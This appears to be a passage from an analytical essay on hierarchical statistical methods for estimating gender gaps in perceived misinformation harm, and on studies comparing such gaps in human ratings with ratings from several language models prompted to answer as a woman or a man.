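Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, reaches the same conclusion from the Bayesian side. If the analyst treats all values of the between-group standard deviation as equally plausible beforehand, the estimate with one or two groups is in effect infinite, and no shrinkage occurs. A usable estimate requires at least three groups, and with only three it can still be poor. Gelman's example is a set of eight experiments, one per school, on coaching for the SAT, a US college admissions test scored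 from 200 to 800. With all eight schools, the data pointed to a standard deviation between schools of less than about 20 points. With only the first three, the range of plausible values extended far beyond anything realistic. For fewer than about five groups, Gelman recommends adding outside knowledge, such as a prior distribution that makes unrealistically large values unlikely.

### Pooling the gender gap across claims

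The coaching experiments also suggest a way around the problem. Each school's result is the difference between pupils with and without coaching, and the analysis pools these differences across schools. A researcher can likewise pool group differences across claims. There are only two sexes, but people can rate hundreds of rumours, each with its own gender gap.

Claims also fall into topics. Rumours about abortion probably have more in common with one another than with rumours about tax, so the model needs three levels:

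observed gap = true gap + sampling error, with variance v

true gap = topic mean + claim deviation, with variance τ²

topic mean = overall mean δ + topic deviation, with variance ω²

The structure is ordinary. The statistician Partha Lahiri wrote out a three-level model of this form in a question that Gelman answered in his blog post *3 new priors you can’t do without*. Lee uses the simpler version without topics for trials that compare treated and untreated pupils at many sites. The pooling works the same way for a gender gap, but sex is not randomly assigned, as treatment is in those trials, so the gap describes a difference without identifying its cause.

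If individual ratings have standard deviation s, the sampling variance of a gap is

v = s² × (1 / number of women + 1 / number of men)

For a 1-to-6 harm scale with s = 1.5 and 50 people of each sex, v is 0.09, so each gap has a standard error of 0.3 points. This example also uses invented values of 0.1 for the overall mean gap, 0.2 for the standard deviation between topics and 0.15 for the standard deviation between claims on the same topic.

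Each observed gap now shrinks toward the mean gap for its topic, with a weight of τ² / (τ² + v), or 0.2, on the observed gap. Suppose women rate a rumour 0.9 points more harmful than men do. If the rumour concerns abortion and the average gap for that topic is 0.5, the pooled estimate is 0.58. If it concerns a topic with an average gap of zero, the estimate is 0.18. The estimates differ because the other rumours on the two topics have different average gaps.

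The model also gives the expected size of a gap. Because the three sources of variation add up, the true gaps have a root mean square of

√(δ² + ω² + τ²) = √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.0225) = 0.27 points

Researchers more often report the average absolute gap. For a normal distribution centred on zero, this is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. With the small positive mean assumed here, the true average absolute gap is 0.22 points. Sampling error would raise it to 0.32 in the survey, and would produce an average of 0.24 even if women and men agreed about everything. In this example, that noise floor is larger than the true average.

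The correction has to subtract v from the average squared gap, because variances add. Absolute gaps don't add this way, so subtracting the noise floor from the observed average gives 0.32 − 0.24 = 0.08, far below the true 0.22.

How well this works depends on the number of claims. With 20 unrelated claims, the estimated true standard deviation of the gaps would fall between 0.11 and 0.33, allowing one standard error either way around the correct 0.25. With 200, the range narrows to between 0.22 and 0.28. Grouping by topic makes the estimate less precise, because 200 claims on three topics still provide only three topic means, and the variation between topics is then as hard to estimate as the variation between Gelman's three schools. Judkins and Liu found a similar limit in simulations of 50 states with 30 respondents each. When the states differed very little, every method, including the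 constrained ones, estimated the range badly.

If the same people rate every claim, a sample that happens to include more women than men who rate everything as harmful will show a wider gap on every claim. If this general tendency accounts for a third of the variance between individuals, then with 50 people of each sex it alone gives the overall mean gap a standard error of 0.17, which is larger than the assumed mean of 0.1. Adding claims does not reduce this error. The error does not affect the spread of gaps between claims, because it shifts all the gaps equally. The variance to subtract from that spread is therefore 0.06, and subtracting the full 0.09 would make the true gaps look too similar.

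Pooling across claims also helps with the false positives that arise from testing many gaps. Among 200 gaps, about ten will appear statistically significant at the 5% level even if none is real. The usual correction widens every confidence interval but leaves the estimates unchanged. In *Why we (usually) don’t have to worry about multiple comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2008) recommend moving the estimates toward one another instead. They point out that this helps most when the true differences vary little, which is also when false positives are the greatest concern.

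### The amplification ratio and the slope

With the true gaps estimated in this way, amplification has a definite measure. The amplification ratio divides the size of the simulated gaps by the size of the true human gaps:

amplification ratio = √[average squared simulated gap / (average squared human gap − average v)]

In the example, the average squared gap in the survey is 0.1625, and subtracting the 0.09 due to random variation leaves 0.0725. A model whose gaps have a root mean square of 0.40 matches the raw survey almost exactly, but its amplification ratio is about 1.5. If each simulated gap comes from only a few runs of the model, it also contains random variation, which the researcher should subtract or reduce by running the model more often.

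The ratio measures only the size of the gaps, so a model can score 1 while assigning them to the wrong claims. To check for this, a researcher can plot the human gap on each claim against the simulated gap and fit a straight line. A slope of 1 means that when the simulated gap is 0.1 points wider on one claim than on another, the human gap is also 0.1 points wider on average. With a slope of 0.5, the human gap is only 0.05 points wider. A slope of zero means that the simulated gaps carry no information about which claims divide women and men, and a negative slope means that the human gap tends to fall as the simulated gap rises. The intercept also matters, because a model that adds the same amount to women's ratings of every claim could still have a slope of 1.

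This example uses three models and four invented claims, two about reproductive health and two about the army. The true gaps average zero to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | True gap | Model that doubles every gap | Model with gaps on the wrong claims | Model with one gap per topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion law | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Contraceptive side effects | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
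| Army recruitment | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Conscription | −0.6 | −1.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| **Amplification ratio** | | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| **Slope** | | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| **Typical error** | | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.20 |

The model with gaps on the wrong claims has the largest errors, even though its ratio is perfect. Predicting no gender gap on any claim would do better, with a typical error of 0.45. Doubling every gap produces errors as large as predicting no gap, but halving the simulated gaps removes those errors entirely, whereas no rescaling can correct gaps that are on the wrong claims.

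When the gaps average zero, as they do here, the two measures are connected through the correlation between simulated and true gaps:

slope = correlation / amplification ratio

Unless the correlation is perfect, a model cannot have both a ratio of 1 and a slope of 1. The estimates from the survey with 50 respondents per group show the same trade-off if one compares distances from the common value. Raw averages have a ratio of 1.73 and a slope of 0.33, constrained estimates have a ratio of 1 and a slope of 0.58, and pooled estimates have a ratio of 0.58 and a slope of 1. Gelman calls a slope of 1 calibration, meaning that among all the groups with a pooled estimate of 55%, the true average is 55%.

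A fact-checker who wants the best guess about a single rumour should therefore prefer a model with a slope of 1, and should expect its predicted gaps to be somewhat narrower than the true ones. A researcher who wants a simulated population with realistic divisions should prefer a model with a ratio of 1 and accept larger errors on individual claims. How much larger they are depends on the correlation between the predicted and true gaps. If the ratio is 1 and the gaps average zero, the model is more accurate than a prediction of no gap only when that correlation is above 0.5.

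Sampling noise can also distort the slope, depending on which variable goes on which axis. Noise in the horizontal variable pulls the slope toward zero, while noise in the vertical variable makes the slope less precise but does not bias it. The noisy human gaps therefore belong on the vertical axis. If a researcher put them on the horizontal axis, a perfect model would get a slope of only 0.41 in the survey with 50 people of each sex. Replacing the raw human gaps on the vertical axis with pooled ones would flatten the line by the same factor, because pooling shrinks them all toward the overall mean.

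Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) address a less obvious version of this problem in *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling*. They estimate how effective each job-training centre in the US Job Corps programme is compared with centres in similar local conditions. One of their measures of those conditions is the average outcome of the centre's control group, the young people who were not given access to the programme. The effect at each centre is the average for those with access minus this control-group average. If a control group does unusually well by chance, its average rises and the estimated effect falls, which pushes a regression of effects on control-group averages towards a negative relationship. A researcher who asked whether the gender gap is wider on claims that men consider harmless would have the same problem, because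 a sample of unusually relaxed men lowers the men's average and widens the gap. Huang and colleagues avoid this bias by estimating all the true values and the relationship between them in a single model, which in their simulations reduced errors most where each centre had few participants.

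## What human data show about gender and the perceived harm of misinformation

Large surveys suggest that women and men worry about online misinformation to almost the same degree. The clearest figures come from Statistics Canada's *Concern about misinformation* (2025), which found that 59.2% of Canadian women and 59.1% of men were very or extremely concerned about it in October 2023. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the true gap is probably under 4 percentage points in either direction. Concern varied much more by age, from 46% among people aged 15 to 24 to 68% among those aged 65 to 74, and by education, from 46% among people who had not finished high school to 66% among those with a degree.

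Other surveys also suggest little difference by gender. In a poll by the Canadian broadcaster CPAC (2024), concern about misinformation was fairly even across groups, while concern about online hate and bullying was slightly higher among women. Poushter, Fagan and colleagues (2025), in *False information online as a threat*, report that a median of 72% of adults across 25 countries see false information online as a major threat. They describe differences by age, ideology and support for populist parties, including a 22-point gap between American liberals and conservatives, but don't mention any by gender. They would probably have mentioned a large gender gap, though the omission doesn't prove there was none.

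Other questions about misinformation show small gender gaps. Statistics Canada's *Shifting perceptions of misinformation in Canada* (2026) found that 48.6% of women and 45.5% of men thought it had become harder to tell true information from false over the previous three years, a difference that remained after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics. Men were more likely to say they saw suspected misinformation at least once a month (82.6%, against 77.4% of women), but this difference was not significant after adjustment.

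American men and women have also differed on whether government and technology companies should restrict false information. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans Favor Protecting Information Freedoms Over Government Steps to Restrict False News* (2018), men were somewhat more likely than women to put freedom of information first. Pew's *How Americans view government restriction of false information online* (2021) found women still more open to restrictions by both government and companies. The most recent figures, in Pew's *Support dips for U.S. government, tech companies restricting false or violent online* (2025), show 51% support for government restrictions and 60% for company restrictions. The report breaks support down by party but not by gender. Democrats were 15 points more supportive than Republicans of government restrictions and 26 points more supportive of company restrictions.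 Since American women are more likely than men to be Democrats, party could account for part of the gender gap.

Gender gaps are wider on questions of personal safety. *Women are less comfortable expressing opinions online than men* (Stevens, Enock and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,992 British adults from an online panel. The sample matched the population by age, gender and ethnicity but was not randomly selected. Women saw harmful content about as often as men but were more afraid of being its target, and 23% of women felt comfortable expressing political views online, compared with 40% of men. The survey covered 15 harms, including misinformation, cyberstalking and sexual threats, so the overall result is weak evidence about misinformation itself.

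None of these surveys asked people to judge particular claims. A fact-checker needs to know whether women see more harm than men in a specific rumour, and men and women could disagree about how harmful a rumour is even if they are equally worried about misinformation in general.

### Topics on which women and men differ

To find claims likely to divide the sexes, Neumann and colleagues started from the 2020 American National Election Studies. They picked four topics on which women and men had given different answers to policy questions:

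| Topic | Answer | Women | Men | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Upset if the Supreme Court reduced abortion rights | 51.4% | 42.8% | 8.6 |
| Transgender rights | People may use the bathrooms of the gender they identify with | 55.3% | 47.9% | 7.4 |
| Race | The federal government treats white people better than Black people | 50.3% | 46.1% | 4.2 |
| Immigration | Unauthorized immigrants may qualify for citizenship without penalties | 19.0% | 15.3% | 3.7 |

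The other three answers to the immigration question differed by 1.7 to 3.0 points. Neumann and colleagues describe such gaps as relatively small but statistically significant. The widest is about 0.17 of the standard deviation of individual answers.

They expected these differences to carry over to judgments of harm. Research on public opinion suggests that American women, on average, give somewhat more weight than men to equality and social welfare. Women might therefore see more harm in false claims that threaten a particular group, while men might worry more about those that affect the economy or personal freedom. This is plausible, but the election survey cannot test it. People's views on abortion law, for example, may not predict how much harm they see in a false claim about abortion, which may also depend on whether they think anyone will believe it. The policy gaps indicate which topics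 to examine, but not how much men's and women's ratings of harm should differ.

### What TopicMisinfo contains

Neumann and colleagues then collected ratings of harm in a dataset called TopicMisinfo, which has 160 claims, 109 false and 51 true. Most come from a Google database of recent fact-checks by organisations such as Snopes and PolitiFact. These cover the four topics above and five others on which the researchers expected little disagreement. The tenth "topic" is 26 attention checks, such as the statement that a circle is round.

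American workers recruited online for $15 to $20 an hour rated each claim from 1 to 6 on four questions. The relevant question here is whether a claim harms some demographic groups more than others, which is narrower than how harmful it is overall. One health claim in the dataset is that eating borax, a cleaning product, is good for you. Eating borax could poison anyone, but a worker who thinks the claim endangers everyone equally should rate it 1. Health claims accordingly averaged only about 1.3.

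Neumann and colleagues collected 1,998 sets of ratings and kept 1,592. They dropped duplicates and all ratings from anyone who judged 80% or fewer of their attention checks correctly. The remaining ratings came from 27 people. Neumann and colleagues attribute 69% of these ratings to men, although their counts by topic give 67%. None came from people who identified as non-binary. Although one of the four divisive topics is Black Americans, only 2% of the ratings, or about 32, came from Black workers. The average worker supplied more than that, so they may all have come from one person.

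*Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2025) gives the average ratings by topic. The standard errors below are calculated from the paper's standard deviations and assume that the ratings are independent.

| Topic | Claims | Ratings by women / men | Women's average | Men's average | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 19 | 61 / 119 | 4.93 | 3.18 | 1.75 | 0.24 |
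| Black Americans | 12 | 37 / 78 | 4.86 | 3.73 | 1.13 | 0.33 |
| Illegal immigration | 14 | 37 / 88 | 4.14 | 3.01 | 1.13 | 0.31 |
| LGBTQ issues | 14 | 45 / 93 | 4.96 | 3.96 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| US politics | 43 | 120 / 280 | 1.98 | 1.53 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Sports | 5 | 17 / 27 | 1.41 | 1.07 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Weather and climate | 8 | 21 / 42 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Health and science | 10 | 30 / 71 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
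| Entertainment | 9 | 23 / 63 | 1.04 | 1.36 | −0.32 | 0.13 |

Both sexes rated the attention checks close to 1, with gaps of 0.04 or less.

The gaps are widest where Neumann and colleagues expected them, but they are surprisingly large. The abortion gap is about one standard deviation of individual ratings, six times the equivalent gap on abortion in the election survey. Perhaps judgments of harm to groups divide women and men much more than opinions on policy do. Or the few women who rated these claims may have been unusually concerned about them, or the few men unusually unconcerned.

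### The noise floor for a single claim

Spread over 160 claims, the ratings come to about 6.6 by men and 3.3 by women per claim. If ratings of the same claim by people of the same sex have standard deviation s, the standard error of a claim's gap is

s × √(1/6.6 + 1/3.3) = 0.67 × s

The noise floor, meaning the average absolute gap that chance alone would produce, is 0.80 times the standard error, or 0.54 × s. The published tables give standard deviations by topic, not by claim. For both sexes together, these are about 1.7 on the four divisive topics. They include some differences between claims, so 1.5 is a reasonable value for s. The standard error is then 1.0 point and the noise floor 0.8 points. Even if women and men agreed completely about a set of controversial claims, their average ratings would typically differ by 0.8 points on a scale that spans five points.

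The noise floor is slightly higher for real claims, because they received about nine ratings each, while the attention checks received about 13. Without the attention checks, the average claim has 2.9 ratings by women and 6.4 by men, which raises the noise floor to 0.56 × s. The floor is even higher for claims that only one or two women rated. On claims that nearly everyone rates 1, s is small, so the floor is low too.

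Chance errors fall in both directions. Suppose women and men agree about two rumours, but by chance the women's average rating is 0.8 points higher on the first and 0.8 points lower on the second. The average gap is zero, which is correct, but the average absolute gap is 0.8, which looks like substantial disagreement. Collecting ratings of more claims makes the average gap more accurate but leaves the average absolute gap near 0.8.

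Absolute values also hide real differences. With a standard error of 1.0, these are the average absolute gaps that a researcher should expect:

| True gap on every claim | Expected average absolute gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 1.17 |
| 1.75 | 1.78 |

A true gap of 0.3 is almost indistinguishable from no gap, while a gap as wide as the one on abortion is barely distorted. The distortion is therefore greatest for claims on which men and women differ little.

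In their 2024 comparison with a language model, Neumann and colleagues subtracted the absolute human gap on each claim from the absolute simulated gap. Noise inflates the absolute human gap, so the result understates amplification unless the simulated gap is equally noisy. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by keeping the sign of each gap.

### Twenty-seven people

Each worker rated about 59 claims on average. Workers who tend to give high harm ratings shift the gender gap on every claim they rate, so the topic averages are less precise than they would be if each rating came from a different worker. The noise floor for a single claim is unaffected, because each worker rated it at most once.

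How much this matters depends on how the variance between raters divides into two parts. One part is a lasting tendency to rate claims high or low, with share ρ, and the rest is specific to the claim. Women gave a third of the ratings, so suppose that 9 of the 27 workers were women and that everyone contributed equally. The sampling variance of the average gap over a set of claims is then

s² × [ρ × (1/9 + 1/18) + (1 − ρ) × (1/ratings by women + 1/ratings by men)]

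The four divisive topics together have 180 ratings by women and 378 by men, with an average gap of about 1.3 points. Setting s to 1.7 for both sexes gives these results:

| Share of variance due to lasting tendencies | Standard error, abortion gap | Standard error, average gap on four topics | Independent ratings that would be as precise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.27 | 0.15 | 558 |
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.26 | 190 |
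| 30% | 0.44 | 0.40 | 82 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 52 |

No published figure shows which row is right. A share of 30% would not be surprising, since the relevant tendency includes both how a person uses the scale and their politics. Someone who strongly supports abortion rights may rate every false claim about abortion as harmful. At 30%, the 558 ratings carry about as much information as 82 ratings from separate people, and a 95% interval for the average gap runs from roughly 0.5 to 2.1 points. If two of the nine women had supplied half of the women's ratings, the standard error would rise from 0.40 to 0.45.

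Even in the bottom row, the intervals for the abortion gap and for the average of the four topics exclude zero. Women therefore probably see more of this kind of harm than men do, at least among the sort of people who take on such work. The size of the difference is far less certain. A simulated gap of 2 points would be four times a true gap of 0.5 points but would match a true gap of 2.

The same few women probably produced the wide gaps on all four topics, so these gaps should not count as four separate confirmations of the same finding. The narrow gaps on sports and weather don't show that these women rate claims as other women would, because nearly everyone gave those claims a 1, which left little room for a tendency to give high ratings to appear.

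Both papers test for significance by resampling the ratings of each claim separately, as if every rating came from a different person. Their p-values therefore leave out the uncertainty from having only 27 raters.

### What pooling can recover

Pooling the gaps across claims, as in the model described earlier, would use these data better than treating each claim alone. The published tables are enough for the first step, which compares topics. Without the attention checks, the nine gaps have a variance of 0.42. Sampling error accounts for about 0.06 of this if the ratings are independent, which leaves a true variance of 0.36, or a standard deviation of 0.6 points between topics. The pooling weights range from 0.77 to 0.95, so the estimates change little. The abortion gap shrinks from 1.75 to 1.60 and the gap for Black Americans from 1.13 to 1.02.

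These weights are probably too high, because the ratings are not independent. The standard deviation of 0.6 also comes from an unusual mix of topics. Neumann and colleagues deliberately chose some topics that should divide the sexes and others that should not, so their topics probably differ more than a typical week's rumours would.

The tables do not show how much the true gaps between women and men vary from claim to claim within a topic. If the true gaps on abortion claims have a standard deviation of 0.5 points around the topic average, the standard error of about 1.15 for one such claim gives a pooling weight of 0.16. If women rated one claim 3 points higher than men did, the pooled estimate would then be 1.95, close to the topic average of 1.75. With a standard deviation of 1.0, the weight would be 0.43 and the estimate 2.3. In either case, most of the estimate comes from the other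 abortion claims. The data can support a statement about abortion rumours in general, but they contain little information about which of these rumours divide women and men most.

A full analysis needs the individual ratings and an identifier for each worker. Neumann and colleagues promise to put the dataset online with the final version of their 2025 paper. The analysis would add each worker's tendency, both overall and on each topic, to the three-level model of gaps. It should also treat the ratings as ordered categories, because so many are 1s.

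Even the best model could not make up for having only 27 people. If lasting individual tendencies account for 30% of the variance, a sample of 100 women and 100 men would reduce the error from those tendencies from 0.38 points to 0.13, even if each person rated only a few dozen claims.

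## Experiments that ask models to rate misinformation harm as a man or a woman

Neumann and colleagues collected the ratings from those 27 workers to test language models against them. In 2024 they found that GPT-3.5 Turbo exaggerated gender gaps. In 2025 they tested seven model versions, and the newer ones mostly gave nearly the same ratings whether asked to answer as a woman or as a man. All seven date from 2023 and 2024, several generations behind current models, so the findings are best treated as historical.

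### GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024

For every human rating of a claim, Neumann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for one rating under a persona of the same gender. If seven women and three men had rated a claim, the researchers prompted the model seven times as a woman and three times as a man. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output, to 0, so repeated ratings of the same claim hardly varied.

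Neumann and colleagues tried two prompt wordings. Prompt 1 contained the claim, an instruction to answer as if the model were a woman (or a man), and the same harm question the workers had answered. It ended with an unfinished sentence that mentioned the gender again and needed only a number to complete it. Prompt 2 mentioned gender once, at the start, followed by the six possible answers, the claim and an instruction not to explain the reasoning. They chose these formats partly to prevent refusals, in which the model replies that an AI has no personal opinions.

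People and models may use a six-point scale differently, so the researchers standardised the two sets of ratings separately, expressing each rating as a number of standard deviations from the average of its own set. For each claim they then calculated

E = (|simulated gap| − |human gap|) / √(1 + variance of human ratings + variance of simulated ratings)

and averaged E over the claims on a topic. A positive value means that the simulated gaps are wider than the human ones. The denominator gives less weight to claims on which ratings vary widely.

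To test whether chance could explain a positive value of E, they used a bootstrap. For each claim, they pooled the real and simulated women's ratings, then drew a new "human" set and a new "simulated" set from the pool. They did the same for men, and repeated the whole procedure 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which E was larger than the observed value.

| Topic | E, prompt 1 | E, prompt 2 |
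|---|---|---|
| Health and science | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| Black Americans | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Abortion | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| US politics | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Weather and climate | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Entertainment | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Illegal immigration | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| LGBTQ issues | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Attention checks | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Sports | −0.03 | −0.02 |

All the values are significant at the 5% level except the two for sports and the one for immigration under prompt 2. The largest is for health and science, where women's and men's average ratings differed by only 0.05 points. Exaggeration this uneven would change which claims rank highest when a fact-checker sorts them by gender gap. Errors on US politics would also affect a lot of fact-checking, because such claims made up about a quarter of the dataset and a large part of the English-language fact-checks in Google's database. GPT-3.5 rated these claims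 as more harmful overall than the workers did. Neumann and colleagues suggest the model may have treated political parties as groups that a claim can harm, which people tend not to do.

Prompt 2 roughly halved the exaggeration on most topics, but not on US politics, and increased it on LGBTQ issues. Neumann and colleagues attribute the difference between the prompts to the second mention of gender in prompt 1. A language model's output depends on the order of the text before it, so the word "woman" just before the answer may make a stereotyped rating more likely. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the prompts also differ in where the claim appears, whether they list the options and whether they tell the model not to explain its answer. Adding a second mention of gender to prompt 2 would have isolated its effect. Neumann and colleagues point out that users can only tell which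 wording is more accurate by collecting human ratings, which simulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

They also ran both prompts without mentioning gender and compared the results with each sex's ratings. On abortion, the neutral ratings were much closer to men's. Their average squared distance from men's ratings was 0.86 under prompt 1 and 0.57 under prompt 2, compared with 2.16 and 1.69 for women's. Noise does not explain this gap. Fewer women rated each claim, which could make their averages noisier and so more distant from any prediction, but men disagreed more among themselves, and the two effects nearly cancel out. On US politics, the difference was smaller (0.98 for men and 1.33 for women), and noise accounts for more than half of it.

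### Seven model versions in 2025

The 2025 study tested OpenAI's GPT-4, three versions of its GPT-3.5 Turbo (released in June 2023, November 2023 and January 2024), Meta's Llama 3, Mistral Large and Amazon's Titan Text Premier. Neumann and colleagues again set the temperature to 0. Most of the results below use prompt 1.

The first test needed no human ratings. A model should show no gender gap on the attention checks and some gap on abortion, and none of the seven versions did both. The GPT-3.5 versions showed gaps of 0.20 to 0.38 standard deviations on the attention checks. GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral showed no significant gap on either the attention checks or abortion. Titan showed significant gaps on both.

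Some individual ratings are bizarre. Titan gave the claim that radio waves can spread every disease the lowest harm rating, 1, when answering as a man and the highest, 6, when answering as a woman. Llama 3 gave a 6 in both roles to the claim that a woman who has an abortion will never be able to have children, which left no room for a gap because the scale stops at 6.

For the main comparison, Neumann and colleagues subtracted the human gap from the simulated gap on each claim and averaged the differences by topic. This time they kept the sign of each gap, counting it as positive when women's ratings were higher. The results are in standard deviations:

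| Topic | GPT-3.5, June 2023 | GPT-3.5, Nov. 2023 | GPT-3.5, Jan. 2024 | Mistral | Titan | GPT-4 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 1.14 | 0.10 | 0.32 | −0.69 | −0.65 | −0.89 | −0.89 |
| Black Americans | 0.88 | −0.08 | −0.14 | −1.15 | −0.59 | −0.84 | −0.65 |
| Illegal immigration | 0.56 | −0.56 | −0.37 | −0.37 | −0.40 | −0.75 | −0.44 |
| LGBTQ issues | 0.51 | −0.72 | −0.15 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.44 | −0.53 |
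| US politics | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.22 | 0.14 | −0.31 | −0.09 |
| Health and science | 1.05 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.31 | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| Weather and climate | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.46 | −0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| Entertainment | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Sports | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.13 | −0.11 | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Attention checks | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.00 | −0.14 |

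The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 exaggerated the gender gap on almost every topic. The two later versions did so mainly on topics where women and men roughly agree. GPT-4, Llama 3, Mistral and Titan understated the gap on all four divisive topics. On abortion, the human gap was about 0.95 standard deviations and GPT-4's was 0.89 smaller, so GPT-4 gave almost the same ratings as a woman and as a man.

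Two entries in the table are easy to misread. On entertainment, the men in the human sample gave higher ratings than the women, so even a model with no gap gets a positive value, such as GPT-4's 0.18. On claims about Black Americans, the human gap was only about 0.6 standard deviations, so Mistral's −1.15 implies a reversed gap, with higher harm ratings when the model answered as a man.

Neumann and colleagues suggest that the newer models may be giving an "implicit refusal", in which a model answers the question but shows no disagreement between women and men. They also note that a safeguard against stereotyping could weaken a model's ability to simulate real differences. They did not test either idea.

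The same model could still exaggerate or flatten the gap between women's and men's views of abortion claims, depending on the wording of the prompt. With prompt 2, which the researchers reran on five of the seven versions, the November 2023 and January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 flattened the gap, with differences of −0.77 and −0.41.

### Changes between versions of one model

The three versions of GPT-3.5 show most clearly that amplification can appear and disappear without any change in the prompt. Between June and November 2023, the simulated men's ratings of abortion claims changed by an average of 1.25 points, while the simulated women's changed by 0.11. The gap narrowed because the men's ratings moved toward the women's. On claims about Black Americans, the men's ratings rose by about two points. On LGBTQ issues, they rose by 1.86 points and then fell by 1.07 in the next version, while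 the women's ratings stayed stable.

Even on attention checks, such as whether a circle is round, the average rating changed by 0.19 points for simulated men and 0.51 for simulated women over the seven months between the first and last versions. Public opinion on such questions presumably did not change in that time. An organisation that tracked opinion with the model could have mistaken a software update for a change in men's attitudes, particularly if it had no human survey from the same period. Using one fixed version avoids this problem for as long as the provider keeps that version available.

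### Neutral answers outside the range

The average opinion in a population of women and men must lie between the women's average and the men's. Suppose a model rates a claim 5 as a woman, 3 as a man, and 6 as an average person. Even without survey data, we can tell that at least one of these ratings is wrong.

Neumann and colleagues applied this test to GPT-3.5 (the January 2024 version), Llama 3, Mistral and Titan, using four neutral wordings and the four divisive topics. Of the 64 combinations of model, wording and topic, 13 (about 20%) passed. GPT-3.5 passed with all four wordings on abortion but with none on the other three topics, and Mistral never passed.

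They conclude that in the remaining 80% of cases, the neutral ratings were more extreme than both the women's and the men's. The test does not quite establish this, because it looks for a single mix of women and men that fits every claim on a topic. A model whose neutral rating matched the woman's on half the claims and the man's on the other half would fail, even though every neutral rating stayed within the range of the two. The test is also harder to pass for models that flatten gender gaps, because when the ratings for women and men are identical, the neutral rating must match them exactly. The failures still show that users cannot treat the three sets of ratings as a coherent picture of one public, and the exact reason for each failure matters less for that conclusion.

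### How sampling noise affects the two studies

Sampling noise widens the absolute human gaps in the 2024 study, so its statistic E understates how much a model with little randomness exaggerates group differences. Assuming the true gap is the same for every claim on a topic, the published standard deviations and numbers of ratings suggest that this bias lowers E by only about 0.02 on abortion, by about 0.1 on the other three divisive topics, and by up to 0.2 on US politics and on health and science. Without this bias, the value for health under prompt 1 might be about 0.9 instead of 0.72.

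The noise floor is highest on divisive topics such as abortion, where raters disagree most. The bias on abortion is still small because noise barely changes a gap that is already wide. On health claims the noise floor is low, but the measured gap is also small, and almost all of it is noise.

The bootstrap does not remove the bias. It draws the "human" and "simulated" ratings from the same mixture, so noise widens both gaps equally and the resulting values of E centre near zero. But a model that reproduced every true gap exactly, with almost no randomness, should score below zero. The 2024 test therefore detects exaggeration too rarely. The p-values are calculated as if every rating came from a different person, which has the opposite effect.

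The 2025 study kept the sign of each gap, so chance errors largely cancel out across claims. The noise floor therefore cannot explain why GPT-4 and the other newer models appear to flatten gaps, but the explanation could still be that these particular workers were unusual. If lasting individual tendencies account for 30% of the variance between raters, as assumed earlier, the human gap on each divisive topic has a standard error of about 0.25 standard deviations.

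By that measure, the flattening on abortion and on claims about Black Americans is more than two standard errors from zero for all four newer models. The results are weaker for immigration, where only GPT-4 passes that threshold, and for LGBTQ issues, where Llama 3 and Titan barely pass it. Averaged over the four topics, the shortfall ranges from 0.54 for Titan to 0.73 for GPT-4, with a standard error of about 0.22, so the flattening remains but its size is uncertain.

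So does the exaggeration by GPT-3.5 from June 2023. Its excess is more than four standard errors from zero on abortion and about eight on health and science. The later versions still exaggerated on health claims, but the evidence does not show that they exaggerated on the divisive topics.

Another uncertainty is that standardising the two sets of ratings separately could inflate or reduce the measured exaggeration, depending on the model. The human ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. If a model's were 1.4, a one-point gap would equal 0.71 standard deviations in the simulation but 0.56 among people. Standardising could not create a gap on health claims where the raw ratings had none, or hide a wide gap between GPT-4's ratings as a woman and as a man.

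Setting the temperature to 0 also did not make every model fully consistent. As a man, GPT-3.5 from January 2024 always gave a 1 to the statements that a circle is round, that an almond is a nut and that diamonds are expensive. As a woman, it averaged 1.71, 2.25 and 3.14. These averages match a model that answers 6 in one of every seven runs, one of every four and three of every seven, respectively, and 1 in the rest. If so, the gap on these statements came from occasional extreme answers rather than slightly higher ratings each time. With so few runs, a single 6 can produce a gap of 0.71 points, so the simulated ratings also contain some noise. Running each prompt a hundred times would be inexpensive and would settle the question.

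### Amplification ratios across topics

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the amplification ratio. Adding the human gap on each topic to the differences in the 2025 table gives the simulated gaps. Across the nine topics, leaving out the attention checks and removing sampling noise from the human side, the approximate ratios are:

| Model version | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 2.7 |
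| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 1.3 |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 1.3 |
| Mistral | 0.6 |
| Titan | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 | 0.2 |

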